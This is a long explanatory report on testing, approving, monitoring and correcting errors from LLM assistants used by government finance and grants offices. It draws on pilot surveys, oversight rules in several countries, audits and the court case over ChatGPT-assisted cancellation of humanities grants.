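The final survey had too few replies to establish whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier. Nava's chatbot had a Net Promoter Score of 11 in the pilot. This score is the percentage of respondents who rate their willingness to recommend a tool at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below. Since 40% gave the chatbot a 9 or 10, about 29% must have given it a 6 or less. The project's accuracy results come from the multiple-choice experiment, so the pilot doesn't show whether clients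 got better advice.

Low use limits what a trial can measure. Even if all 61 caseworkers had access, they typed only about 560 prompts. Spread evenly over eight classes of question, that would be 70 per class. A sample of 70 can show accuracy above 95% only if every answer is right. A finance office should estimate how many questions staff will ask before it starts, and either run a longer trial or include fewer classes.

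Use may fall because staff distrust the tool, forget about it, or have learned the answers they needed. The office should ask the people who stopped using it why they did, since the remaining users are likely to be the most satisfied.

### What staff can report

Surveys and interviews are a good way to find gaps in a tool. Nava's caseworkers wanted the chatbot to list local shelters and hotlines, which it couldn't do. They also wanted a "last updated" date on every answer so that they wouldn't pass on old rules. Indonesian officials asked KemenkeuGPT's developers for sources and consistent language. Staff can also report how much time they think they saved and describe errors they noticed.

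Staff can't measure accuracy in a survey, because they don't know about the errors they missed. The Los Angeles caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a poor one, and most callers to Canada's tax agency were satisfied despite the errors auditors found.

Specific survey questions are more informative than general ones. In Colorado, every adjudicator called the tool useful, but only two said it often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with the tool to drafts written without it. For the other adjudicators, Magesh and colleagues found no clear difference.

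### A questionnaire about the last answer

A useful questionnaire asks about one specific answer. This sample questionnaire shows the official's last question and the tool's reply at the top, so the official doesn't have to remember them. It covers answers the official rejected as well as those they used.

| Question | Possible replies | What the office compares them with |
|---|---|---|
| What did you need to find out? | Free text | The question in the log, in case it left out an important fact |
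| Did you open the source? | Yes, and read the passage; yes, briefly; no | The log of opened links |
| What did you do with the answer? | Used it unchanged; changed it; didn't use it | The experts' grade |
| What did you change, and why? | Free text | The points the experts required |
| What did you decide or advise? | Pay; refuse; ask for more information; other; nothing yet | The payment or case record |
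| Has anyone since found an error in the answer? | Yes, with details; no; don't know | The experts' grade |
| How long did it take, including checking? | Minutes | The comparison group's times |
| What was missing from the answer? | Free text | The list of documents in the store |

The tool should send the form at a random time each fortnight. If staff choose when to fill it in, they will tend to report unusually good or bad answers. The office should repeat the question about later errors after a month, because staff discover some mistakes only when a charity complains or someone checks the accounts.

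Someone who asks 40 questions a fortnight and someone who asks two will each receive one survey form. To describe the typical answer rather than the typical user, the office should weight each reply by the number of questions that person asked, so the first person's reply counts 20 times as much as the second's.

Each survey form needs the identification number of the logged answer it refers to. A small team outside the official's line management should match the forms to the log and remove names before anyone else sees the results. Staff are unlikely to admit that they didn't check the source if their manager will read the reply.

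### Joining the replies to the graded answers

Experts who have not seen the forms should grade every answer the forms ask about, including those for which nobody replied. They should also grade a separate random sample of all logged answers, which gives the office its main measure of accuracy during the trial.

In an invented example, the office sends out 300 forms, one for each answer, and gets 180 back. The experts find that 168 of the 180 answers with a returned form are right (93%), compared with 102 of the 120 without one (85%). An office that graded only the answers with returned forms would overestimate accuracy. The officials who return forms report two errors, while the experts find 12 in the same 180 answers.

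| What the official did | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the source and used the answer unchanged | 95 | 3 |
| Opened the source and changed or rejected the answer | 10 | 3 |
| Used the answer unchanged without opening the source | 60 | 5 |
| Changed or rejected the answer without opening the source | 3 | 1 |

Officials used eight of the 12 wrong answers unchanged. In five of those cases they hadn't opened the source, so showing the relevant passage beside the answer might help. In the other three they had opened it and still missed the error, perhaps because the document was out of date. The office should look up what each of the eight officials decided and contact them immediately, because a real payment or refusal may depend on the answer.

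If the changes corrected the errors, officials caught four of the 12, or 33%. With so few errors, the true catch rate could be from 14% to 61%, so the office still needs to plant errors to estimate it properly.

### When to stop the trial

The office should write its stopping rules before the trial begins, when nobody is attached to the tool yet. It should immediately suspend a class of question if staff act on even one severe error. It should do the same if several people receive the same wrong answer, and keep that suspension in place until someone has found the cause and checked the log for similar questions.

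For other errors, the office can decide in advance how many wrong answers would lead it to suspend a class. If the threshold is 95%, it could suspend a class when experts find ten or more wrong answers in the first 100 they grade. A tool that is exactly 95% accurate would do that badly only about 3% of the time. The experts need to grade answers within days, and if they fall far behind, the office should pause the trial until they catch up.

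The office should also stop if staff with the tool act on clearly more wrong answers than the comparison group, even if the tool's accuracy is above the threshold. Those staff may have stopped checking rules they used to look up. High satisfaction is no reason to continue in any of these cases. Low satisfaction or falling use may mean the trial will never produce enough answers to justify its cost, but it doesn't make the tool unsafe.

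## Signing off the tool: evidence, records and independent checks

By the end of a trial, an office has test scores, a catch rate, graded answers from real work and a survey. A senior official then has to decide whether staff may rely on the tool. The official should decide separately for each class of question, because a tool may find current rules reliably and still misapply their exceptions. Every approval should have an end date.

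### Who decides

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guidance on checking analysis, divides the work among four roles. The commissioner requests the analysis and sets out what it is for. The analyst carries it out, the assurer checks it, and the approver confirms that the checks were adequate. For an assistant, the commissioner would be the head of the team that will use it, and the analyst would be the development team. One person can hold several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

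The official who answers for the payments and refusals that the tool will inform should approve it. Guidance in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) similarly recommends that a tool's "senior responsible owner" should ideally be accountable for its use in operations, not just its technical delivery. HM Treasury named its Chief Data Officer as the owner of HERMeS, a reasonable choice for a general search tool. But if an assistant informs grant payments, the head of grants has more reason than a chief data officer to worry about a wrong refusal.

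### What the file should contain

The approver needs a file that is short enough to read and detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The table gives sample entries for one type of question in a fictional grants office.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Questions that ask for a rule in the current scheme guidance, but not whether a particular charity qualifies |
| Version | The model, its instructions, the search settings and the list of documents on March 1, 2027 |
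| Accuracy | 122 of 124 held-out questions right, against a threshold of 95% |
| Severe errors | None in 124 answers, so the true rate could still be about 2.4% |
| Staff without the tool | 4 of 100 answers wrong |
| Catch rate | Staff caught 28 of 40 planted errors, so the true rate is probably between 55% and 82% |
| Trial | Experts graded 310 answers and found 9 wrong, of which staff used 4 |
| Known failures | The tool misses exceptions that appear only in an annex |
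| Continuing checks | An expert grades 25 answers a week, with the expert's name and hours |
| Withdrawal | Staff act on a severe error, experts find 10 wrong answers in 100, the supplier changes the model, or nobody is available to grade |
| End date | September 30, 2027 |
| Signatures | The developer, the assurer (with any objections) and the approver |

Suppose the same office also tested the tool on 60 questions that apply a rule to a case, and it got 57 right. That is exactly 95%, but the true accuracy could be anywhere from 86% to 98%. The approver should allow the first class of questions and hold back this second class until the office has run a larger test.

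The file should list every held-out test, including the ones the tool failed, because a pass on the fifth attempt may have been luck.

Giving an approval an end date works better than giving it a review date. With a review date, the tool stays in use if nobody holds the review, but with an end date, software can switch off a class of question on the day its approval ends. The Government Analysis Function calls this end date a "sunset date". The approval should end early if the model changes.

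The office also has to decide which logs to keep. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains how records law applies to the inputs, outputs and audit trails of AI tools. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* that using AI doesn't by itself create a federal record, so an office can't assume that anyone will preserve the logs. For each answer that informs a payment or refusal, it should keep the question, the reply, the retrieved passages, the version of the tool and the official's decision. The passages are needed to tell later whether the search or the model caused an error.

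### Why the builder should not be the only tester

Developers have to test their own tool, but they are badly placed to judge whether it is good enough. They know which wordings work, and they may read a vague reply generously because they know what the tool was meant to retrieve.

Developers can also inflate a score without meaning to. Suppose a tool gets 90 of 100 questions right and the threshold is 95%. The developer reviews the ten failures and drops six because the questions seem ambiguous. The score is now 90 out of 94, or 95.7%, and the tool passes. Each deletion may look reasonable, but the developer didn't look for ambiguous questions among the 90 that the tool got right. If staff ask ambiguous questions in practice, the six belong in the test.

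The White House budget office (OMB) requires some independence in reviewing riskier uses of AI. Under its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), someone in the agency who took no part in development must review the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the person who signs to accept the risk. This is a weaker check than repeating the test, because a reviewer who sees only "95.7%" cannot know about the six missing questions. The assurer, who keeps the held-out questions, should also choose the graders and receive every reply in full.

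Small offices may not have a suitable reviewer. The Government Analysis Function suggests exchanging reviewers with another department or hiring the Government Actuary's Department, which checks models across the public sector. HMRC has a small team that reviews analysis from the whole department. The energy department trains its assurers on a deliberately sabotaged model, which is the same idea as planting errors in a reviewer's queue.

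### Do the rules cover a tool that only informs?

Governments differ on whether their AI rules apply to an assistant that an official consults before making a decision. For example, a grants official might ask the assistant whether a small charity can have its first instalment in advance, read the reply and then decide.

In the United States, whether a tool faces extra duties depends on how much the official relies on its reply. OMB imposes these duties on "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that AI used for decisions about critical federal benefits and loans is high-impact. Having a person make the final decision doesn't automatically exempt the tool, but OMB accepts that AI can contribute to such a decision without being a principal basis for it.

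In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, interpreted "principal basis" in a way that exempts many tools from the safeguards. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM thinks a tool's output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The memo is about hiring, but a grants office could use the same argument. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still be exempt.

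OPM's argument holds only if officials review the answers. In the invented trial in the previous section, they used 65 of 180 answers without opening the source. Unless they already knew the rule, they were relying on the assistant alone. An office that wants the exemption should first use its logs and tests with planted errors to show that staff check the answers.

Canada's rule is clearer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that assists or replaces human judgement in administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes a system that only provides information to the officer who decides. One of its examples is a "chatbot that officers use to recommend a course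 of action". The directive would therefore cover the grants assistant. It wouldn't cover software that applies a legal rule needing no judgement, such as a minimum age. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding law.

Australia's rules would also cover the assistant. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on December 15, 2025. Its scope criteria, which the agency publishes alongside *Appendix A*, include any AI that will "materially influence administrative decisions" affecting people or organisations, or that is designed to use personal, sensitive or security-classified information. An assistant that searches classified budget papers is therefore in scope even if no payment depends on its answers.

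The UK's transparency standard requires central government departments to publish a record of certain tools. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies this duty to tools with a "significant influence" on decisions that affect the public, including tools that meaningfully assist a decision. The grants assistant probably qualifies, because its answers can affect whether a charity gets paid. A purely internal chatbot, such as one for IT support, does not qualify.

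The AQuA Book applies to analysis, which it defines as collecting, manipulating and interpreting information for use in decisions. It covers AI but doesn't mention staff assistants. A department could argue that looking up a rule isn't analysis, but that argument would be harder to make about a tool that compares ten years of spending.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Covers an assistant that only informs? | Testing before use | Human oversight | Accuracy figure |
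|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for a high-impact decision | Tests that reflect real use, an impact assessment and an independent review | Trained operators and oversight suited to the use | None |
| Canada's directive (2023 text) | Yes, if the decision affects a client's rights, privileges or interests | Tests for bias and other unfair effects, with outside experts for all but the lowest impact level | A person makes the final decision at the two highest levels | None |
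| Australia's policy | Yes, if it materially influences an administrative decision | A completed impact assessment, with agreed measures to reduce risk | A board or senior executive governs high-risk uses | None |
| UK transparency standard | Yes, if it significantly influences a decision that affects the public | None, because the duty is to publish | None, but the record describes the arrangements | None |
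| UK AQuA Book | Probably, if its answers count as analysis | Checks by the analyst and an independent assurer | An approver signs off the work, not each answer | None, but the commissioner and analyst agree an acceptable level |

Canada's four impact levels range from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. Under the 2023 text of the directive, a department's most senior official has to approve a system at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, has to approve one at the fourth. The government amended the directive in June 2025, so offices should check the current version.

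A tool can pass a bias test and still be inaccurate, because giving every charity the same wrong answer treats them all equally. OMB's requirements are closer to what a finance office needs, because the impact assessment has to compare the AI with the agency's existing process. OMB also tells agencies to check that suppliers haven't trained their systems on the test data. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model may test it by asking questions and examining the replies, which is how an office would use a test set.

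The US and Canadian rules also differ on pilots. OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where it can. Canada's directive applies in full once a pilot contributes to decisions about real clients. The Canadian approach is safer for a finance office, because a trial can still lead to a charity being refused money.

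In Australia, some assistants already in use may not have been assessed yet. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* gives agencies 12 months from the policy's start to begin assessing new uses, and until April 30, 2027 to deal with existing ones. After that, agencies must recheck an assessment whenever a use changes materially, and review high-risk uses at least once a year. The Department of Finance states that it applies the government's assessment tool and technical standard, according to a copy of its statement from ANU Cybernetics, but this doesn't show what the department found.

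None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy. This is sensible because no single figure suits every question, but it also means an office can comply without choosing one. The AQuA Book comes closest to preventing this, since it calls for the commissioner and analyst to agree on acceptable accuracy before the work starts. The American and Canadian rules both require human oversight of riskier uses, but neither requires an agency to measure how many errors people catch.

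### What HERMeS's public record shows

The model performance field in HM Treasury's record for HERMeS contains only the scores that OpenAI's GPT-4o model achieved on general benchmarks. These include 88.7% on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 83.4% on reading comprehension and 90.2% on writing code.

None of these benchmarks tests whether HERMeS can answer a question from Treasury documents, and they measure the model without the HERMeS search. The record describes one score, 53.6%, as a measure of general knowledge, but it appears to come from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score is therefore better than the description suggests, but GPQA doesn't test knowledge of spending rules either.

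Sign-off files in the United States may soon contain many scores like these. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that agencies must now obtain benchmark results from suppliers of language models. The same rules, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also require that staff be able to report outputs that breach the government's principles. Benchmark scores can help an office choose between models, but the office still needs to test the finished tool.

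The record's section on impact is more relevant. HM Treasury reports that it regularly assessed whether outputs were "relevant and representative of the information provided to the tool", and held focus groups during development. Partly because of this work, the team changed the tool's instructions, its search method and the number of passages it retrieves. But the assessments measured something close to faithfulness, so an answer that accurately repeated the old £100,000 severance limit would have passed. The record omits the number of questions, who graded the answers and how many were wrong.

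The record shows that the Treasury checked HERMeS's output, acted on what it found and told staff to verify answers against the source. It doesn't show how often HERMeS is right, how many errors staff catch or whether the tool is better than a keyword search.

Nor does it show that the Treasury has no such figures. The form is meant to explain a tool to the public, and most teams can write one in three to five hours once they have the information. The Treasury may not have had to publish it, because purely internal chatbots are exempt. Anyone who wants the results could request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

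A useful performance entry can be short. An invented example might read: "Two officials from outside the development team graded replies to 150 staff questions. They judged 129 correct (86%). Nine of the 21 wrong replies relied on superseded documents." Another department could use this entry to judge whether the tool was worth copying and what to fix first.

### How auditors examine these tools

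Auditors usually arrive after an office has approved a tool, and they often start with its paperwork. In September 2026 the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports lending to small firms, published a review of how the agency governs AI. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency had no final AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and it hadn't convened its AI governance board.

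The inspector general paid particular attention to a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had left the pilot out of its public inventory. Managers said it wasn't high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The fraud tool doesn't answer staff questions, but a finance office could easily have the same dispute about an assistant that tells staff which claims look ineligible. The agency accepted all six recommendations, and the inspector general will close them when it sees evidence that the agency has carried them out.

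The recommendations concern governance, and an agency could follow all six while using a tool that is often wrong. Auditors have to test the answers to find out whether they are right, as the Auditor General of Canada did by phoning the tax agency's contact centres. They could test a staff assistant in a similar way, for example by choosing 50 past payments, putting the questions behind them to the approved version of the tool, and comparing the replies with the rules in force when each payment was made. They could also check whether the office withdrew the tool when its own conditions required it. Auditors can do both checks only if the office has kept its logs and a record of each version.

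An office shouldn't rely on a future audit as its independent check, because staff may have applied a misread rule for a year before auditors find it.

### Will staff wait for approval?

Slow approval can do harm if staff use public chatbots while they wait. Those tools have no access to the office's guidance, the office has no log of the answers, and staff may paste in confidential material.

In an invented example, an office withholds a tool that is 93% accurate because the threshold is 95%. Staff ask 500 questions a week, get 2% wrong on their own, and catch half of any assistant's errors. About 17 or 18 wrong answers a week would get through if staff used the tool for every question, compared with 10 if they worked without any assistant. But if staff take some questions to a public chatbot that is 80% accurate, the total rises above 10, and withholding the tool causes more errors than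 releasing it once the chatbot handles about 19% of the questions.

There is less evidence on whether staff behave this way. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained of "overly cautious" agencies, but was referring to those that avoided using AI in hiring, not to employees who used it without permission. An office can check by comparing visits to public chatbots from its network before and after it offers an approved tool, though this will miss staff who use their own phones.

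It is better to speed up approval for questions where a wrong answer does little harm than to lower the threshold for every question. If the threshold for these questions is 80%, a test of 22 questions can be enough. Two experts who each spend five minutes per reply can grade it in less than four hours between them. A test of 124 questions for a 95% threshold takes them about 21 hours, so grading does not explain an approval that takes nine months. OMB recommends letting trained officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level and streamlining approvals for closely related uses. For example, a team leader could approve the tool for questions about reminder dates within a week, while the head of grants decides whether to approve it for questions about advance payments.

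In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If an office loses the reviewers that an approval relied on, the approval no longer holds, because the tool has to be more accurate to break even. The approver then has to withdraw any class of question that can't meet the higher accuracy threshold.

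## Finding and correcting errors after staff have relied on an answer

Even a tool that meets its accuracy threshold gives wrong answers, and staff will act on some of these. Suppose staff ask an assistant 2,000 questions a month, it gets 5% wrong, and tests with planted errors show that staff catch 70% of wrong answers. Staff would then miss 30 of the 100 wrong answers each month, or 360 a year, and these would affect payments, refusals and advice. An office that approves the tool on these figures is accepting those errors, so it needs a way to find and correct them.

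### What a monthly sample finds

Suppose an expert grades a random sample of 100 answers each month, or one in 20. On average, the sample will contain about five wrong answers, but only 1.5 of the 30 wrong answers that staff missed. There is a 21% chance that it will contain none of those 30.

The sample is more useful for detecting a decline. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the expert will find about ten wrong answers a month instead of five. An office that suspends the tool when the expert finds ten or more wrong answers in the monthly sample of 100 has a 55% chance of suspending it in the first month and an 80% chance within two months. If the office takes the full two months, staff will have missed about 120 wrong answers.

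The expert can find more errors by drawing more of the sample from subjects where mistakes are likely. Suppose 200 of the month's answers concern rules that changed recently, and these contain 15 of the 30 uncaught errors. If the expert grades 50 of those 200 and 50 of the other 1,800, the expected number of uncaught errors in the sample rises from 1.5 to about 4.2. To estimate overall accuracy from this sample, the office has to weight the results, because each graded answer in the first group represents four answers and each in the second represents 36.

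Finding one error can also help the office find others. If 12 of the 30 uncaught errors each month come from the same outdated paragraph, a random sample has a 46% chance of including at least one of those 12 in the first month and an 84% chance of including at least one within three months. Once the expert has seen one, the office can search its log for the rest.

Complaints can reveal errors that a sample misses, but only if someone checks whether the same mistake affected other people. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, appeals tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in March 2017 that averaging annual income did not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish the decision. The ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using averages against other people until November 2019. A finance office should send every successful complaint to the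 expert who grades the sample, so that the expert can check whether an assistant's answer caused the error.

### What the log has to contain

To trace an error, the office needs to know which answers contained it and what officials did with them. The table shows a log entry for the hypothetical severance case, in which an assistant gave an official the old £100,000 limit.

| What the tool records | Sample entry | How the office uses it |
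|---|---|---|
| Answer number and time | 48213, February 3, 2026, 10:42 | To identify the answer in case files and letters |
| User and reviewer | The official's name; no reviewer | To ask who else received the answer |
| Question and earlier conversation | "Does this payment need Treasury approval?" | To see whether the official left out a necessary fact |
| Answer as displayed | "No. The accounting officer can approve it." | To find other answers with the same mistake |
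| Text of the retrieved passages | The paragraph with the £100,000 limit | To tell whether the search or the model failed |
| Document version and dates | July 2025 guidance, replaced in November 2025 | To find every answer that used this version |
| Tool version | The model, instructions and search settings | To repeat the question under the same conditions |
| Decision | Settlement offer, case 1197, February 4, 2026 | To find the decision that may need correcting |

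The log should contain the passages themselves as well as links to them. A tool like HERMeS copies every change a team makes to its folder, so an old link might open a newer text than the one the model received.

The decision is the hardest item to record because the official usually makes it in another system after closing the assistant. For questions marked "allowed with review", the tool can require a case number before it answers. For other questions, the payment form can include a box for the answer number.

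Even then, some decisions will be missing. An official might ask once which costs a scheme excludes and apply the answer to 30 claims over the next six months. A colleague might copy the answer into a template letter. When the office finds a wrong answer, it should ask everyone who received that answer where they used it, and search shared folders for its wording.

The log will contain confidential details about claimants and staff, so only a small group should be able to read it. The office should keep each entry for as long as someone can challenge the decision or an auditor may examine it. If managers use the log to rank employees, some employees will switch to a public chatbot.

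### From one complaint to 39 refusals

In another invented case, a small charity complains on June 3 that a grants office wrongly refused to pay it in advance. An expert finds that the assistant gave the official the general rule of payment in arrears but left out the exception for small charities. On April 14 someone had replaced the scheme guidance in the document store with a file that lacked the annex containing the exception.

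The office immediately stops the tool from answering questions about advance payments and directs staff to a named colleague. It shouldn't wait to find the cause, because a delay may lead to more wrong refusals. The missing annex also covers late claims, so the office suspends those questions too. Before anyone repairs the tool, the office saves a copy of the documents, settings and log, since a repair could destroy the evidence.

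The office then looks for other affected cases. Because the error came from a missing paragraph, the office searches for questions about advance payments since April 14 for which the tool did not retrieve the exception. If the cause were an outdated paragraph, it could search for every answer that used it. The search finds 62 questions. Case records link 35 to a refusal and 15 to some other outcome. The remaining 12 have no case number, so someone phones the officials who asked and finds four more refusals, for a total of 39.

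An official who did not make the original decision reviews each of the 39 refusals, starting with the charities most likely to run out of money. The official works from the rule and the application, without the assistant's answer, and finds that 23 charities qualify for payment in advance and 16 don't, so automatically reversing all 39 refusals would have created 16 new errors.

The office writes to all 39 charities, including the 16 whose result hasn't changed, because their original decisions also ignored part of the rule. Each letter explains the mistake, gives the new decision, and tells the charity how to challenge it or claim for a loss. If the appeal deadline is close, the office should write before finishing its review, and extend the deadline if the law allows. The office may also have told some charities by phone not to bother asking for an advance. Those charities have no refusal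 on file, but a notice on the scheme's web page may reach some of them.

Staff need to hear about the error as well. Officials who received one of the 62 answers may remember the wrong rule and apply it without asking again.

### Repairing and retesting the tool

Restoring the annex fixes this error, but the next replacement file could also be missing a section. The office should therefore have software compare each replacement with the old version and alert the document's owner if a section has been dropped.

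After the repair, the developers ask the tool the failed question again, along with variants that change the charity's size and access to cash. They then rerun the whole development set, because a repair can break answers that used to be right. They should compare individual answers as well as totals, because a tool might get 118 of 124 questions right both before and after a change that fixed five answers and broke five others. The tool has to pass a test on new held-out questions before the office allows questions like the failed one again.

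A model update requires the full held-out test even if the documents and instructions stay the same. The new model may perform worse, as some did in the food assistance test. Its answers may omit a condition that the old model's answers included, or contain fewer follow-up questions.

The catch rate can also change. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 95% to 97%, so wrong answers fall from 100 to 60 a month. If staff trust the new model more and catch only 50% of its errors instead of 70%, they will still miss 30 a month. The same number of errors would reach payments and refusals, even though the accuracy test would show an improvement. The office should therefore also plant errors from the new version.

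Some suppliers update a model without changing its name. When negotiating the contract, the office should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes to the model. It can also have software ask the tool the same 50 questions every night and alert someone when an answer changes in substance. This would catch some unannounced updates and some accidental changes to the documents.

When a rule changes, the office needs to run a narrower test, but it has to update the agreed answers first. For the severance limit, the test needs one question about a payment in September 2025 and another about a payment in December, because staff still ask about old cases. If the new document isn't ready on the day the rule changes, the office should suspend questions about that rule until it is.

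### The cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025 the Trump administration ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency that funds research and public programmes. Staff from DOGE, the cost-cutting team behind the Veterans Affairs contract tool, had used ChatGPT to look for grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Although they were sorting grants rather than looking up rules, the court case that followed shows in detail how hard it can be to trace and correct decisions informed by a language model.

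The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion And Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how staff gave ChatGPT a one-line prompt asking whether a grant related to DEI, without defining the term. They also gave it short descriptions of the grants instead of the applications in which scholars had explained their projects.

Without a definition of DEI, nobody could say whether an answer was right. The cancelled projects included books about the AIDS activist Larry Kramer, opponents of white supremacy in the segregated South, and the smuggling of antiquities into American museums. One reader might count all three as DEI and another none. The full applications would have given the model better information about each project, but still no definition of DEI.

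The court ruled against the government on May 7, 2026. The terminations covered more than $100 million in grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. Judge Colleen McMahon found them unlawful for three reasons:

- Congress had given DOGE no authority to end the grants.
- The terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the government had discriminated against grant holders for views favourable to DEI and for perceived links to the Biden administration.
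- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because the government had classified grants by race, sex, religion and other characteristics without a rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

None of these grounds makes it unlawful for an agency to use a language model or depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong. DOGE would still have lacked authority if the tool had been more accurate, and might have used it to discriminate by viewpoint more efficiently.

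The court found that the tool's classifications were the government's own. An agency that acts on a model's label therefore can't escape a discrimination claim by blaming the software. The finding matters to finance offices whatever they use a model for, although the case concerned constitutional rights, not a misread spending rule.

The grant holders waited a long time to find out how the government had decided to end their grants. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that they received no notice before losing them. When they sued, the government produced fewer than 30 documents from the endowment to explain about 1,400 terminations. In December 2025 the court found this record incomplete because it lacked a shared spreadsheet that officials from several agencies had used to review the grants, and email attachments that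 the final approvals were based on.

The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026 but withheld 96, which the court ordered it to hand over in February. The evidence also included a text conversation from a senior endowment official's own phone. On March 6, almost 11 months after the terminations, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly groups filed a motion that used these documents to describe the ChatGPT process.

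The endowment could have reviewed the grants much sooner with a log of each description, prompt, reply and final decision. A shared spreadsheet that people can overwrite is a poor substitute, because it may not show what an official saw when approving a termination. The office should keep a locked copy of whatever the official relied on.

The grant holders could still get their money because in July 2025, before the case ended, the court suspended the termination of the scholars' grants and stopped the endowment from giving their funds to anyone else. In its final judgment, the court ordered the government to withdraw the terminations and permanently barred it from enforcing them.

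The government appealed on July 6, 2026, and the appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. In August McMahon ordered that 2.5% of the restored funds be held back in case the grant holders' lawyers are entitled to fees. The lawyers had asked for 15%. Some grant holders may therefore receive less than their original award even after winning.

### Who is responsible inside the office

A charity or supplier that receives a decision sees it as the office's, whichever company built the model. Depending on the contract, the office may be able to recover some of its costs from the model's supplier, but it shouldn't make the person affected wait until any dispute over those costs is settled.

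Responsibility inside the office depends on what went wrong. The official is responsible for the decision and for carrying out the required checks. The document's owner is responsible for an outdated rule, and the person who approved the tool is responsible for letting staff rely on it. In a British department, the accounting officer is responsible for the spending as a whole.

An official who followed the approved procedure shouldn't face discipline just because an answer was wrong. If the office approved the tool knowing that staff would miss about 30 errors a month, blaming each error on whoever happened to receive it would be unfair and would discourage staff from reporting mistakes.

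Managers may worry that officials will stop checking if nobody blames them for errors, but the office can hold officials responsible for the checks rather than the outcome. An official who read the passage and confirmed its dates has done the job, even if an exception was missing from the document store. Approving a payment without opening the source skips a required step, even if the answer was right.

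### What an affected person can recover

Someone the office has wrongly refused can usually ask it to reconsider. They can also appeal some decisions to a tribunal, and a court may be able to review whether the decision was lawful. But a court that finds a decision unlawful often sends it back to the office instead of ordering a payment.

In one of the American grant cases, in July 2025, McMahon declined to order the endowment to pay the scholars directly, ruling that such an order had to come from the Court of Federal Claims, which hears many claims for money against the US government. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court blocked a mass freeze on grants from the Biden era but held that agencies can't be forced to pay them out. A grant holder can therefore win one case and still need another to get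 the money. A small charity may not survive that long, so an office that finds its own mistake should correct it without waiting for a lawsuit.

People who relied on wrong advice are often in a weaker position, because they may never have been entitled to what the official promised. The leading American case, Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), involved an outdated rule, like the severance example. Charles Richmond, a former navy welder, asked a navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Staff described a rule that Congress had already changed and gave him an out-of-date form. He took on extra work and lost six months of pension payments. The Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't recover the money, because the government may pay out public funds only as the law allows, whatever its employees have told people.

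There are good reasons for this rule. If wrong advice created a right to payment, an official could in effect spend money that Congress had never approved, and an assistant that gave 200 people the same wrong answer could commit the government to 200 such payments. But the rule also leaves citizens to bear the losses from the government's mistakes, even when they had no practical way to check the advice.

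English law gives people somewhat more protection. A court can hold a public body to a clear and unqualified assurance if the person disclosed the relevant facts and it would be unfair to break it. In 2023 the High Court ruled against the Department for Work and Pensions when it tried to recover an overpayment from a claimant who had questioned the payments and been told they were correct. But courts generally won't make a public body do something it has no legal power to do. An answer that begins "this depends on your circumstances" is also unlikely to count as a clear assurance.

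Compensation may be possible even when the original promise isn't enforceable. Suppose a grants official, relying on a language-model assistant, tells a charity that the office's grant scheme covers staff training. The charity spends £8,000 on a course, and the office then discovers that the scheme excludes training. The office may have no power to pay the £8,000 as a grant, but it could still consider compensation under the Treasury's guidance if it accepts a legal liability or a strong moral obligation. If it refuses, the charity can complain to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration and can recommend a payment but can't order one.

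The charity's claim will be much easier to assess if the official gave the advice in writing, because both sides will have a record of it. The message should state the facts the official assumed, the rule and its date, and the answer number from the log. The charity can then correct a wrong assumption before it spends the money.
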